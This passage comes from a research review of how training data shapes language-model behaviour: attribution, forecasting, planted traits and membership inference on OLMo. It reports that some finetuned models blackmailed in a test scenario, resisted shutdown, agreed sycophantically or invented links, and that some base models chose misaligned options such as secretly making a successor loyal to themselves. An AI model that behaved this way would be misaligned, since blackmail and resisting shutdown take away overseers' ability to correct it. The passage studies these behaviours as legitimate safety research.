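How researchers measure a behaviour can even affect whether it appears new. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy benchmarks on the checkpoints of three model families with open training recipes. In every comparison, the SFT model's score was at least 92% of the score after preference training. One benchmark, like Blank and colleagues' test, measures whether a model abandons correct answers. OLMo 3 7B scored 60.5% on it after SFT and 63.8% after DPO, so DPO seems to have changed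 very little.

The two tests differ in difficulty. Yang and colleagues used mathematical and medical questions and four increasingly forceful kinds of objection, some with invented citations. Blank and colleagues objected only once, and only on questions that every model had answered correctly. A harsher test may hide an increase in sycophancy because the SFT model already gives in most of the time. Both results could be right, but Yang and colleagues' result suggests that DPO is a minor cause of sycophancy in OLMo 3, while Blank and colleagues' suggests that it is a major one.

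### Replacing answers instead of removing them

When many training examples contribute to a behaviour, changing their answers can alter it where deleting examples doesn't. In Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (2026), researchers finetuned the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from OLMo 3's SFT data, using either the published answers or new ones by Gemini 3.1 Pro. The model trained on Gemini's answers often doubted that the year was really 2026, and it resorted to blackmail in a contrived test scenario. It did both less when trained on the published answers.

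They then looked for small sets of prompts that could explain each behaviour. For date confusion, they found the 734 prompts where either Gemini's answer or the published one mentioned a date, and for blackmail, the 540 where either answer involved role-play. The model showed the behaviour when it trained on Gemini's answers to these prompts and published answers to the rest, but not when the two sources were swapped. However, dropping these prompts and keeping Gemini's other answers hardly changed the behaviour.

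Google DeepMind suggests that the model may infer how Gemini would treat dates from related behaviour in Gemini's remaining answers, unless other examples show it something different. The method did less to explain Gemini's tendency to express distress when users repeatedly told it that it was wrong, because that tendency depended little on which model had written the answers.

The two DPO studies fit the same pattern. Swapping labels on OLMo 2 worked better than filtering, and reversing labels removed almost all the sycophantic agreement that filtering had failed to reduce. A removal test measures whether the model needed the data. A developer deciding how to fix a dataset often needs to know whether different data would have changed the model's behaviour, which a replacement test measures. But a successful replacement doesn't prove that the original answers caused the behaviour, because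 the new ones may have suppressed something the model learned elsewhere.

### What the small training run can't settle

A LoRA adapter trained on 1% of the data is also a limited stand-in for SFT. About half of the speed-run model's answers were unusable as an assistant's answers. Rosser and Lee noticed that models that scored low on the seven behaviours often scored low as assistants too. Their tests may therefore partly measure how well each run turned the model into an assistant. That depends on the whole dataset and would respond to any kind of removal in much the same way.

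A model also has less chance to learn from rare examples in a short run. The speed-run sample contained about 50 documents that paired "valid" with words about feelings, while the full dataset would contain thousands if they are equally common there. Filtering might therefore work better in a full run, where the model would see more of these examples. The tests could also have missed modest reductions, because a rate near 50% measured on 100 answers has a standard error of five percentage points.

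These limits make the failures less certain but probably don't account for all of them. The same small run was enough to show that refusal could be filtered. Blank and colleagues used OLMo 3's own DPO settings rather than a shortened run, and their filtering failed too. Their result also shows that attribution doesn't simply work for DPO and fail for SFT.

### Why refusal was easier to trace

Both studies succeeded in changing refusal behaviour. Xiao and Aranguri restored refusals that DPO had weakened, while Rosser and Lee reduced refusals that SFT had introduced. In both cases the training stage had clearly changed the behaviour. OLMo 2's SFT checkpoint refused the harmful requests before DPO, and OLMo 3's midtrained model, before SFT, did not start refusing when the researchers prompted it to act as an assistant.

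The relevant examples are also easy to separate from the rest. Whether to refuse comes up mainly when a request is harmful or looks harmful, and a refusal has little in common with an answer that complies. Most other data don't affect whether the model refuses, as the coding-only run confirmed. When Rosser and Lee supplemented the coding data with the examples that the judge or the probe had ranked in the top 25%, the model began to refuse. Removing the examples also reduced refusals, and the two results together are stronger evidence that the examples cause the behaviour than either result alone.

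Bhalla and colleagues found that DPO made four models besides OLMo 2 more likely to comply with harmful requests, two built on OLMo 3 and two on Llama 3.1. According to Ai2 (2026), they traced part of this change to pairs in which the preferred response complied and the rejected one discouraged the request, which they could do because the dataset includes the individual responses. The same research group had forecast such changes from the preference data before training.

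### What passing the planted control predicted

The control predicted which tools would be most useful where filtering worked, since the judge and the probe were the best methods on both the planted behaviour and refusal. It did not predict whether filtering would work on the other six behaviours, because the planted behaviour differed from them in ways that affect removal. Only one half of the data could produce it, and each method could delete as many examples as there were bad ones. The bad half was also mostly about finance, which made it easy to recognise.

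A different planted test would have given more warning that filtering might fail. When Paulo and colleagues finetuned OLMo 3 only on bad career advice, removing the most influential fifth of the examples left most of the misalignment in place. Training on only the top 1%, repeated to keep the run the same length, also produced most of the misalignment. So even a planted behaviour can survive filtering if its cause is redundant, meaning that different parts of the data can each produce it. A control needs similar redundancy to predict how filtering will affect a natural behaviour, and researchers also need to check whether the model already had that behaviour before the training stage they are studying.

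Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* (2026), a summary of work by Bhalla and colleagues, also reports more success with a planted behaviour than with behaviours that came from the real preference data. The researchers altered some of the training data so that the model mentioned goblins in about half of its responses, and their methods found the cause and removed the effect. When they tried the same methods on four narrow behaviours from the real data, the best method gave a statistically reliable reduction in only one, inventing web links on sensitive topics.

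Rosser and Lee's coding-only run was a more useful warning than their planted control, and it required no attribution method. Five of the seven behaviours appeared, clearly or at reduced strength, without the examples that seemed most relevant to them. A sixth, bold text, did not need bold in the data to appear. Refusal was the only behaviour that did not appear, and also the only one that proved easy to filter.

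## Predicting what a dataset will teach before training on it

Attribution methods rank some training example highest for any behaviour, even if no small set of examples caused it. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, a LessWrong post, gives an example from OLMo 3, which had started to go along with users' psychotic beliefs after DPO. The researchers scored the preference pairs with Xiao and Aranguri's activation-difference method. The highest-scoring pair favoured complying with a request, and the lowest-scoring pair favoured refusing one. Both scores make sense, but they don't explain why the model followed the first kind of pair and not the second.

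A forecast has to predict the combined effect of all the examples before training. Training then shows whether the forecast was right, whereas an attribution ranking gets a similar test only if someone removes the top-ranked examples and retrains the model. But a correct forecast can still rest on poor reasoning, and it doesn't necessarily identify the examples responsible.

### OLMo 3's values at each stage

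In the workshop paper *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels tried to forecast changes in a model's "values", meaning considerations, such as playfulness or sensitivity to mental health, that affect how it answers subjective questions. A later LessWrong post describes the work in more detail.

They used an existing test with 43,960 queries, each an implicit choice between two of 265 values. Every query comes with 14 sample answers by Claude 4 Opus, which range from strongly opposing to strongly favouring each of the two values. A judge model compared OLMo's answer with these samples, and the value that the answer favoured more won. The researchers then gave each value a score s, chosen to fit the results under the Bradley–Terry model:

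P(value i beats value j) = 1 / (1 + exp(s_j − s_i))

Values with equal scores each win half the time, and a value that leads by 1 wins about 73% of the time.

Sun and colleagues ranked the values of OLMo 3 7B Instruct at five points: after pretraining, after SFT on step-by-step reasoning, after SFT on ordinary instructions, after DPO and after reinforcement learning. The ranking changed most during instruction SFT and DPO. It changed least during reinforcement learning, possibly because the rewards at that stage depend only on whether answers are correct. Values related to safety, such as trauma responsiveness, rose during SFT and fell during DPO, while others, such as luxury and goal orientation, rose during DPO.

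### Forecasting the changes from activations

To forecast the effect of DPO, the researchers used Xiao and Aranguri's datapoint vector d_i (chosen minus rejected activations) for each pair i. They also used the sample answers to make a vector v_k for each value k. The forecast is

f_k = average over i of d_i · v_k

A high f_k suggests that the chosen responses express value k more than the rejected ones. But the value vectors may share a component that almost any dataset would match, so a positive f_k doesn't by itself mean that the value will rise. The researchers therefore compared only the order of the forecasts with the order of the actual changes.

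For OLMo's DPO stage, the rank correlation was 0.741. Running the method on 1% of a dataset gave similar forecasts, which suggests that the signal is spread throughout the data. Blank and colleagues likewise found that a random part of the same preference data was enough to produce sycophantic agreement.

The LessWrong post covers more models and datasets and is more cautious. Most of its correlations are positive, but it calls the overall results "somewhat inconclusive" and suggests that the approximations may be too simple.

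### The refusal confounder

One reason for caution is that favouring certain values usually means refusing a request. For example, the sample answers that most favour intellectual property rights are consistently refusals. Sun and colleagues gave each value a refusal score, the share of the sample answers most favourable to it that are refusals. Across 12 leading models, the Claude models tended to rank values with high refusal scores near the top, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 tended to rank them near the bottom.

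The 265 values therefore amount to far fewer than 265 independent tests. If DPO makes OLMo refuse less, the values with high refusal scores all fall together. A method that detected only this change would still put many of the values in roughly the right order, and a random guess about whether refusals would rise or fall would be right half the time. Sun and colleagues conclude that most of the value change during DPO came from OLMo refusing less, and that their method was probably detecting only that. A correlation of 0.741 from one training run is much weaker evidence than it would be if the values moved independently.

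Another version of the test used queries that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not refuse and sample answers that contained no refusals. Value changes on this version still correlated with the original refusal scores, though less strongly, so a broader tendency towards caution may explain both. There is some evidence that the forecasts capture more than this tendency. They sometimes matched the actual changes better than the refusal scores did, and they indicated whether refusals would rise or fall, which the refusal scores cannot do.

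### Where the forecasts failed

The clearest failure involved HH-Harmless, a preference dataset in which the chosen responses are safer than the rejected ones. Training on it made OLMo less safe, because even the chosen responses were much less safe than what OLMo would have written. The method had predicted a safer model because it compared the two responses in each pair only with each other, not with OLMo's own responses.

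For SFT, the method subtracts the model's activations on its own response from those on the dataset's response. This failed on both of OLMo's SFT stages. A likely reason is that a base model's response to a chat message is a poor reference point, especially when training is long enough to overwrite much of the model's earlier behaviour.

The method also can't forecast how large a change will be. The researchers trained OLMo on 16,000 of its DPO pairs, then repeated the run with the chosen and rejected labels swapped. Swapping the labels reverses every d_i without changing its size, so the method forecasts changes of equal size in opposite directions. But the swapped labels, which favoured refusal, changed the model's values more, and more predictably. During SFT, OLMo had already learned to be fairly cautious, and reinforcing this was apparently easier than undoing it.

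### Predictive data debugging

Bhalla and colleagues, from Goodfire, published a different method in June 2026. They also studied OLMo 3's preference data, a set of about 260,000 pairs called Dolci, but they didn't start from a list of values. They used features from a sparse autoencoder trained on a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had been through SFT on Dolci data. They sorted these features into 814 clusters that tend to be active together, and the preference pairs into 512 groups with similar content. For pair i and feature cluster m, they computed

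u(i, m) = average over features g in m of [ 1{g active in chosen} − 1{g active in rejected} ]

where "active" means active on more than 1% of the response's tokens. The effect for group k is then

Δ(k, m) = average u(i, m) inside group k − average u(i, m) outside it

Suppose the average for refusal features is −0.30 among pairs about weapons and −0.05 elsewhere. Then Δ is −0.25, and the forecast is that training will make the model refuse less on questions about weapons. Subtracting the average for the other pairs removes differences found across the whole dataset. For instance, if chosen responses are generally longer, more features will be active in them whatever the topic.

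The researchers grouped the pairs by the features active in either response, regardless of which response was chosen. If they had grouped the pairs by the difference between chosen and rejected responses, they would only have rediscovered the differences they had used to form the groups.

The 512 groups and 814 clusters form about 417,000 combinations, so thousands would look significant by chance. Bhalla and colleagues therefore calculated each effect separately on two halves of the data and kept only the combinations whose effects had the same sign in both. A combination with no real effect would still pass this test about half the time. Ranking combinations by the smaller of their two effects provides more protection, because it favours those with large effects in both halves.

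A second version of the method starts from the prompts and looks for features that separate chosen from rejected responses when the prompt concerns a particular subject. It can find rare patterns that often appear in about 0.1% of the data, or roughly 260 pairs.

### How well the forecasts matched

To test the forecasts, the researchers trained the Llama model on Dolci with DPO. They sampled answers to Dolci prompts before and after training and measured how much the activity of each feature cluster changed. The forecasts explained 90% of the variation in these changes (R² = 0.9) for the version that starts from features and 58% for the version that starts from prompts.

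This is a close match, but the test was fairly easy. The prompts came from the training dataset, and the same autoencoder measured both the data and the model's answers. DPO is also designed to make answers more like the chosen responses, so a model that learned what its data demonstrated would score well. The result is good evidence that the preferences in Dolci carry over to the model on familiar prompts. It is weaker evidence about side effects on unrelated subjects, which are the hardest to anticipate.

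Tests on outside benchmarks are more informative about behaviour. They confirmed the forecast that training on Dolci would make models comply with more harmful requests. Many of the preference pairs responsible present the request as fiction. Goodfire describes a prompt about a thriller in which a character has illegally modified a handgun. The model refused the prompt before DPO and tried to comply afterwards.

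DPO also made models refuse fewer harmless requests, so it seems to have reduced refusals in general. Sun and colleagues found the same shift in OLMo with a different test, so it is unlikely to be an artefact of either method. But the main success of both studies was therefore the same prediction, that Dolci would make models refuse less.

### Behaviours nobody had thought to test

The version that starts from prompts turned up the four narrow behaviours that proved hard to remove, all of which became stronger after DPO:

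- praising users for nonsensical ideas about physics
- writing a kind of fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and the fish die
- naming the benchmark that a question came from
- adding web links, almost all of them invented, to answers on sensitive topics

The physics example is the best argument for this kind of forecast. Scores on general sycophancy benchmarks were already high before DPO and hardly changed, so a developer who relied on them would have missed the new behaviour.

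However, the researchers looked through the results by hand and presented some of the "most interesting and egregious" ones, so these four successes don't give a hit rate. Estimating one would require drawing forecasts at random from the whole ranked list and testing each on new prompts.

### Five traits planted in Dolci

Bhalla and colleagues also planted five traits in the data, one at a time: mentioning goblins, cheerfulness, avoiding conflict, formality and overconfidence. For each trait, they rewrote about 87,000 SFT responses, or 5% of the total, to show it. They also replaced the responses in 13,680 preference pairs, again about 5%, so that the chosen response showed the trait and the rejected one was neutral. They changed the SFT data as well because DPO has trouble strengthening a behaviour that the model almost never shows.

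All five traits appeared in the trained models. The researchers then tried four ways to suppress them during DPO:

- *Reward shaping* subtracts a score for the trait from the training signal.
- *Inoculation prompting* adds an instruction to show the trait during training, so that the model has less need to learn it as a general habit.
- *Activation steering* adds the trait's direction to the activations during training, for a similar reason.
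- *Token filtering* leaves out the words that express the trait.

These greatly reduced the traits, although token filtering was less reliable for broad ones such as formality.

This experiment tests removal, not forecasting, because the researchers knew each trait in advance and wrote examples of it to find its direction in the model's activations. Goodfire's discovery of the goblins is strong evidence for forecasting only if the person reading the output didn't know what to look for. Goblins are also an easy case, since counting unusual words in the chosen responses would probably find them too.

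Both organisations that promoted the work have an interest in it. Goodfire is building the method into Silico, its commercial platform for developing models. Ai2, which publicised the results in September 2026, builds OLMo and Dolci and presents the study as an example of what open training data make possible. However, the safety finding is unflattering to Ai2's dataset, and Sun and colleagues support it, whereas the R² of 0.9 is Goodfire's own measurement.

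### Whether reading the text would do as well

Methods that look inside a model are worth the extra work only if they forecast better than methods that just read the data. The LessWrong post compares activations with text embeddings, vectors that a separate model produces to summarise a text's meaning. Activations worked better for DPO and embeddings for SFT. One exception was a dataset of buggy code that lowered some safety-related values. The embeddings captured only ordinary coding content and failed to predict this, while the forecast from activations correlated moderately with the actual changes.

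Goodfire argues that having a language model read a dataset yields only a guess about what another model will learn from it, whereas features let researchers measure this directly. Goodfire reports no measurements comparing the two methods. Features show only how a model represents the data before training, so researchers still have to infer what the model will learn from it.

There is better evidence on how well language models can predict a dataset's effects by reading it. When *From Data to Behavior* defined the forecasting task in February 2026, it said that neither leading models nor human annotators could effectively find the warning signs in such data. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this with more than 5,000 questions about whether finetuning a certain model on a certain dataset would clearly increase a certain failure, such as deception. The 32 datasets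 include harmless data, data written to cause a failure, and samples of real data, including Dolci, with bad examples mixed in. The results below are for the five most capable target models and for datasets that were not used to train the forecasters.

| Forecaster | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The target model itself | 0.448 |
| 17 leading models, asked directly | 0.48–0.65 |
| An open model finetuned on earlier outcomes | 0.682 |
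| GPT-5.6 Sol, given four signals | 0.785 |
| Logistic regression on the same four signals | 0.801 |

Two of the four signals come from a language model that investigates the dataset with search tools: how coherently the data push towards the failure being predicted, and the strongest such push towards any failure. The other two are how often the failure appeared in earlier finetunes and how often the target model already shows it. The regression relied almost entirely on the strongest push towards any failure, so it may be better at recognising a dataset that corrupts a model in general than at forecasting which failure will appear. Chen and colleagues also measured failures with multiple-choice questions, which may not reflect how a model behaves in conversation.

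Datasets that look ordinary are a harder test. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, used automated search to create 6,575 small datasets that change a model's behaviour in ways a reader would not expect. They showed 64 of the datasets to machine-learning researchers, who chose from eight possible side effects, such as acting distressed or resisting shutdown. The 21 researchers who passed an attention check were right 63% of the time. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time, because most datasets had several of the effects and any of them counted as a correct answer.

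GPT-5.6 Sol scored 86% on the same datasets. However, 67% of them made models resist shutdown, so giving that answer every time would have scored higher than the researchers did. When Ye and colleagues counted only each dataset's intended effect, the researchers scored 21% and GPT-5.6 Sol 57%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. A language model can therefore find useful evidence in data that experts mostly can't interpret. GPT-5.6 Sol also had an easier task than the forecasters in the table, because every dataset was known to have at least one of the eight effects, so it never had to recognise a harmless one.

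Chen and colleagues describe Goodfire's method as complementary to their own, but they did not test it on the questions they used. A direct comparison would have to leave out proprietary targets such as GPT-4.1, because Goodfire's method needs access to a model's activations.

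## Checking claims about pretraining data

Most tests of attribution and forecasting use post-training data, because repeating pretraining usually costs too much. Auditors can still test many claims about pretraining data when the corpus is open. They often have to infer what a commercial model's training data contained from the model itself. They can make the same kind of inference about a model with an open corpus, then check it against the corpus.

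### Guessing membership from the loss

*Membership inference* means working out from a model whether a given text was in its training data. The simplest method uses the model's average loss on a text x of T tokens:

L(x) = −(1/T) Σ log p(x_t | x_1 … x_{t−1})

Training a model on a text lowers its loss on that text, so the auditor calls a text a member of the training data if its loss is below a chosen threshold. However, some texts, such as standard software licences, have a low loss whether or not that copy was in the data. Several refinements try to correct for this. One subtracts the loss of a second, reference model. Another divides the loss by the text's size after zlib compression, and a third, Min-K%, averages the loss over only the least likely tokens.

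Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested five such methods on the Pythia models. Pythia was trained on the Pile, and the non-members came from the Pile's test set, which draws on the same sources as the training set. For the 12-billion-parameter model, the loss method had an AUROC of 0.513 over the whole Pile and the best method had 0.558, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The scores were low partly because pretraining uses each text only about once among a vast number of others, and partly because unseen texts share a lot of wording with the training data. In PubMed Central papers from the test set, 41% of seven-word sequences also appeared in the training set.

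Duan and colleagues also changed a single random token in passages from the training data. A loss threshold that flagged 10% of true non-members flagged none of the altered passages. An auditor looking for leaked confidential documents would probably want the method to flag such near-copies.

Earlier studies had reported AUROCs above 0.7, but they took members from before the model's data cutoff and non-members from after it. To see how much this date difference matters, Duan and colleagues replaced the Wikipedia non-members with articles created from August 2023 onwards. The table shows the results for the 12-billion-parameter model.

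| Method | Non-members from the same period | Newer non-members |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.516 | 0.680 |
| Min-K% | 0.517 | 0.719 |
| Loss minus reference loss | 0.579 | 0.796 |

The model is the same in both columns, so the improvement comes from the newer articles, which contain new names and subjects. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) found that simple classifiers with no access to the model could reliably separate members from non-members in published evaluations. Suppose a newspaper audits a model and finds a lower loss on its old articles than on this month's. The difference could arise even if the developer never trained on the newspaper's articles, because other sources in the training data covered the same old events.

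### What stronger tests achieve

The near-chance results might only have meant that the methods were weak, so Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tried one of the strongest known, the likelihood ratio attack, in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. The tester trains many reference models on random subsets of the data, so that each text is in the training set of some models and not others. The tester then checks whether the audited model's loss on a text is more typical of the models trained on that text or of the models trained without it.

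Researchers trained more than 4,000 models with up to 1 billion parameters. With 128 reference models per attack, the AUROC stayed below 0.7 for every model trained once on the standard amount of data for its size. The AUROC rose from 0.620 to 0.744 when they trained a small model twice on half the data, so repetition made training texts easier to detect.

In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 methods for detecting training data on OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They matched members (texts in the training data) and non-members on vocabulary, and on date and quality where possible. As a check, they trained a classifier on word counts alone, which scored 0.50, or chance level. The best average AUROC was 0.68, which the simple zlib method matched. Curated mathematics problems were much easier to detect than other data. When they deliberately mismatched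 members and non-members, scores moved by up to 0.42, so a method that does well on a matched benchmark can still mislead an auditor who has no matched texts.

### One document or a whole collection

The cleanest measurement so far comes from Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, who reran the 50-billion-token midtraining stage of OLMo 2 1B. They prepared 7,814 pairs of documents, matched on source, length and difficulty. A coin flip decided which document of each pair went into the training data, where it replaced some of the original text. Ai2's own run used the same seed and the same data everywhere else, so it shows what the model would have been like without the insertions. For each document d, they computed

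g(d) = L_original(d) − L_rerun(d)

effect = average over pairs of [ g(inserted) − g(held out) ]

For documents that were new to the model and appeared once, the effect was 0.022 nats per token, which makes each token about 2% more likely. The inserted document had the larger gain in 85% of pairs, so a single exposure has a measurable effect.

The trace is rarely strong enough to identify one document, because the effect varies between pairs (standard deviation 0.031). At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of non-members, the test caught only 3.8% of members. If 0.2% of the documents investigated were members, more than 99 out of 100 flags would be false alarms. Short, formulaic texts were easier to detect. With a separate threshold for each source, the test caught 52% of StackExchange posts but only 5.5% of full arXiv papers.

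A collection is much easier to detect than a document. Let d be the average effect divided by its standard deviation, here 0.71. The number of matched pairs needed for an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level is about

n = ((1.645 + 0.842) / d)² ≈ 12.3

or 13 pairs after rounding up. The number depends on how closely the comparison model resembles the audited one.

| Comparison model | AUROC for one document | Pairs needed |
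|---|---|---|
| None (best method) | 0.566 | not reported |
| Checkpoint from before midtraining | 0.603 | 87 |
| Ai2's run with a different data order | 0.745 | 14 |
| Ai2's run with the same order | 0.767 | 13 |

The second-to-last row is the most encouraging for auditors of open models, who could train such a comparison model from a published recipe. All of these figures apply only if the auditor also has similar documents known to be outside the training data. The auditor needs them because arXiv papers that were never inserted still gained 0.042 nats per token, nearly twice the effect of inserting a paper. Training on many other arXiv papers had made the whole category easier to predict. Without such documents for comparison, a publisher could mistake training on similar texts for training on its own, and testing a larger collection would not correct the error.

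Post-training did not remove the evidence. Banaei and colleagues put both models through Ai2's full post-training recipe, and 89% of the average effect remained.

### Planting text at random

It is hard to tell why a model trained on ordinary web data memorised a passage. A widely copied passage may also be simple or famous, so comparing it with a rare one does not isolate the effect of repetition. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by training models on passages whose number of copies was assigned at random.

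The eight main models have 1 or 8 billion parameters and trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens. Each combination of model size and token count has a standard version and a "perturbed" version, whose training data also contain planted book passages, biographies, test questions and other texts. The researchers first removed documents that already matched these texts from the corpus, then randomly chose how many copies of each text to insert, from 0 to 256. Because the number of copies was random, texts with 16 copies and texts with none are equally simple and famous on average, so any systematic difference in how well the model predicts them must come from the copies.

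The texts with zero copies also make ideal non-members. The table shows the AUROC of the plain loss method on the largest perturbed model.

| Copies | Book passages | Biographies | MMLU questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.539 | 0.538 | 0.529 |
| 4 | 0.556 | 0.652 | 0.628 |
| 16 | 0.732 | 0.897 | 0.857 |
| 64 | 0.996 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 256 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Membership inference therefore goes from nearly useless for a text that appeared once to nearly perfect for one that appeared 64 times, at least in a corpus of this size. None of the methods that Wei and colleagues compared used a reference model. The standard choice would be a model closely related to the one being tested, and the OLMo 2 results suggest that this would help with rarer texts.

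When a text appears in training also affects whether the final model memorises it. When Wei and colleagues planted texts only in the first quarter of training, the final model had not memorised them. It memorised texts planted only in the last quarter more than texts whose copies were spread over the whole run. Banaei and colleagues also saw traces fade during midtraining, where documents from the first 4,000 updates kept at most 21% of their peak effect. Yet early documents were about as detectable as late ones at the end of the stage, because the learning rate falls to zero during midtraining and late documents had left a smaller trace to begin with. So a negative result from a membership test is weak evidence that a text was absent, since the model may have trained on it early or only once.

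Hubble can also help check claims that a benchmark score is inflated because the test questions were in the training data. Planting a single copy of each question was enough to raise accuracy on those questions for three benchmarks, but training on planted questions did little or nothing to improve accuracy on other questions from the same benchmarks. On WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, the models did worse on planted questions in a new format than on questions they had never seen. An auditor who checks only a reformatted version could therefore miss that the original score was inflated.

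### Identifying a model by its training order

An auditor may also want to know where a model came from. If a company's chatbot is a finetuned copy of OLMo, for example, Ai2's public record covers most of its training. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the order of the training data to test whether one model is derived from another. Models tend to memorise recent training text better than older text, so any model derived from a training run should predict texts from late in that run slightly better than texts from early in it. An independent model has no such tendency, even if it trained on the same texts in another order.

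The tester samples training sequences x_i with known positions t_i and computes

ρ = rank correlation over i between log[ p_B(x_i) / p_0(x_i) ] and t_i

Here p_B is the probability from the suspected copy and p_0 is the probability from an unrelated model, which corrects for how predictable each text is. Since the developer shuffled the data, every order was equally likely, so the tester can calculate exactly how often an independent model would show a correlation this large by chance. This holds whatever the texts are about, so the test avoids the date problem that undermined earlier membership results. The correlations are small, between 0.001 and 0.1, but they can be detected with enough sequences. With a million sequences, the standard error is about 0.001, so a correlation of 0.01 is ten standard errors from zero.

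Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 finetuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models. The p-value was at most about 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases. The three weakest results came from small Pythia models. Finetuning had obscured their origin only by damaging them so badly that their loss on pretraining text rose from about 3 to between 4.5 and 5.6.

The same test exposed an apparent error in the public record. The documentation for one 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model says that it was trained on a deduplicated version of the Pile, but the order test strongly suggests that it was trained on the ordinary version (p = 10⁻⁶⁰). Duan and colleagues had already noticed that membership inference performance stayed near chance for this model throughout training, while for related models it rose and then fell. They had taken the members from texts that, according to the record, the model saw just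 before each checkpoint, so an incorrect record would explain the anomaly. Most of the tests described here use a public record as ground truth, and this case shows that the record needs checking too.

When only a model's text is available, the evidence is weaker. Counting overlaps between the text and different parts of the training run requires several hundred thousand tokens. A more sensitive method repeats the end of training on reshuffled data, then checks whether the text is more likely under the original model than under the reshuffled ones. Ai2 had released three such runs of OLMo 2 7B. With 640 tokens of text, the median p-value was 0.0014, but a quarter of trials gave a p-value of 0.06 or more.

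### Estimating how often a model saw a fact

Membership tests concern particular texts, but an auditor might only need to know whether a model saw a lot of material on a subject. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, looked for signs of this in the activations. They studied relations such as the one between musicians and their instruments. For some relations, one linear formula approximates how the model gets from subject to answer:

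o ≈ W s + b

where s is the middle-layer activation for "Miles Davis" and o is the final activation that produces "trumpet". To measure how good the formula is, they used it to edit s so that the model should give another musician's instrument, and counted how often this worked.

Merullo and colleagues then counted how often the subjects and answers appeared together in about 2 trillion tokens of OLMo's training data. The counts correlated strongly with the success of the edits (r = 0.82). In OLMo 7B, even at early checkpoints, the edits worked more than 90% of the time on average for relations whose pairs had appeared together at least about 1,000 times. The threshold was about 2,000 for GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters, and 4,000 for OLMo 1B. They did not change the data and retrain, so the results do not show that frequency caused the edits to succeed.

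To test whether the pattern could reveal something about undisclosed data, they fitted a statistical model to OLMo's scores and word counts, then used it to estimate counts for GPT-J. They could check the estimates because GPT-J's data are public. For 65% of the answer terms, the estimate was within a factor of ten of the true count. The share was 42% for estimates based on the language model's output probabilities and 31% for always guessing the average. When they fitted the model to GPT-J and estimated counts for OLMo, the share was only 49%, compared with 41% for guessing the average.

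Single estimates can be badly wrong. The method estimated a count of 974,550 for the constellation Boötes, when the true figure was 2,817. "Princess Diana" appeared 27,094 times, but the estimate was 5,826 when the question was about Prince William's mother and 131 when it was about Prince Harry's. An auditor could use such estimates to compare how often broad subjects appear in the secret training data of an open-weight model, but not to decide whether the data included a particular source.

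### Matching an answer to its training text

With a public corpus, an auditor can also search the training data for wording from a model's answer. Ai2's tool for this is OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025). *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an overview of interpretability research, describes how it works. The tool splits the answer into tokens, finds the longest sequence starting at each word that appears word for word in the training data, and discards any match that lies inside a longer one. It searches using a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus sorted by the text that follows it. Because the list is sorted, the tool can find a sequence by repeatedly halving the part left to search, which takes only about 42 steps even for 4 trillion tokens.

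In one example, the model writes a short biography of Celine Dion, and the matches include "Born on March 30, 1968, in". The overview describes this as attribution of memorised content. The match proves that the phrase was in the training data, but not that the model learned the date from the matched page. Many other pages probably give the same date, some in different words, so the model might have written the same thing even if that page had been deleted from the training data.

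An exact search can also miss the real source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. The tool worked well on snippets of 7 tokens. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, the new names broke the code into short fragments that many files share, and the true source no longer ranked first. Exact search would have the same difficulty tracing a behaviour that a model learned from thousands of differently worded examples.

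Gradient-based attribution doesn't depend on matching words, but Olmo 3's pretraining mix is about 600,000 times larger than the 10 million tokens for which Quirke and colleagues reported gradients. Tests of these methods also tend to avoid pretraining. *TRAK* (2023) traced facts in a language model finetuned on a set of abstracts, using only facts that the model got right after finetuning but not before, and scored the method on whether it found abstracts stating the same fact. That score measures retrieval, which is also what OLMoTrace's search does, and neither replaces retraining. A practical compromise is to use a text search to find candidates in the full corpus, rank them by gradients, and retrain a small model without the highest-ranked ones.

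### Models pretrained on altered data

The most direct evidence about pretraining comes from training models that differ only in a chosen part of their data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered pretraining data to give open-weight models safeguards that are hard to remove by tampering. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues used that paper's unfiltered model as the baseline for studying how text about AI affects a model's own behaviour.

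The researchers compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. For one, they removed documents that mentioned AI or sinister non-human minds. For two others, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved either badly or well. They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as secretly making a successor loyal to itself. The table shows how often the base models chose the misaligned action. The synthetic documents covered scenarios like those in the article questions but not those in the textbook questions.

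| Pretraining data | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The effect of the positive documents was large and extended to scenarios they did not cover. The negative documents had a small effect, which disappeared on the textbook questions. The error bars reflect eight versions of the prompt rather than repeated training runs, so a difference of six points might be chance. The filter was also broad, removing 9.3% of the pretraining documents and replacing them with repeats of others, so the result can't be attributed to stories about dangerous AI alone.

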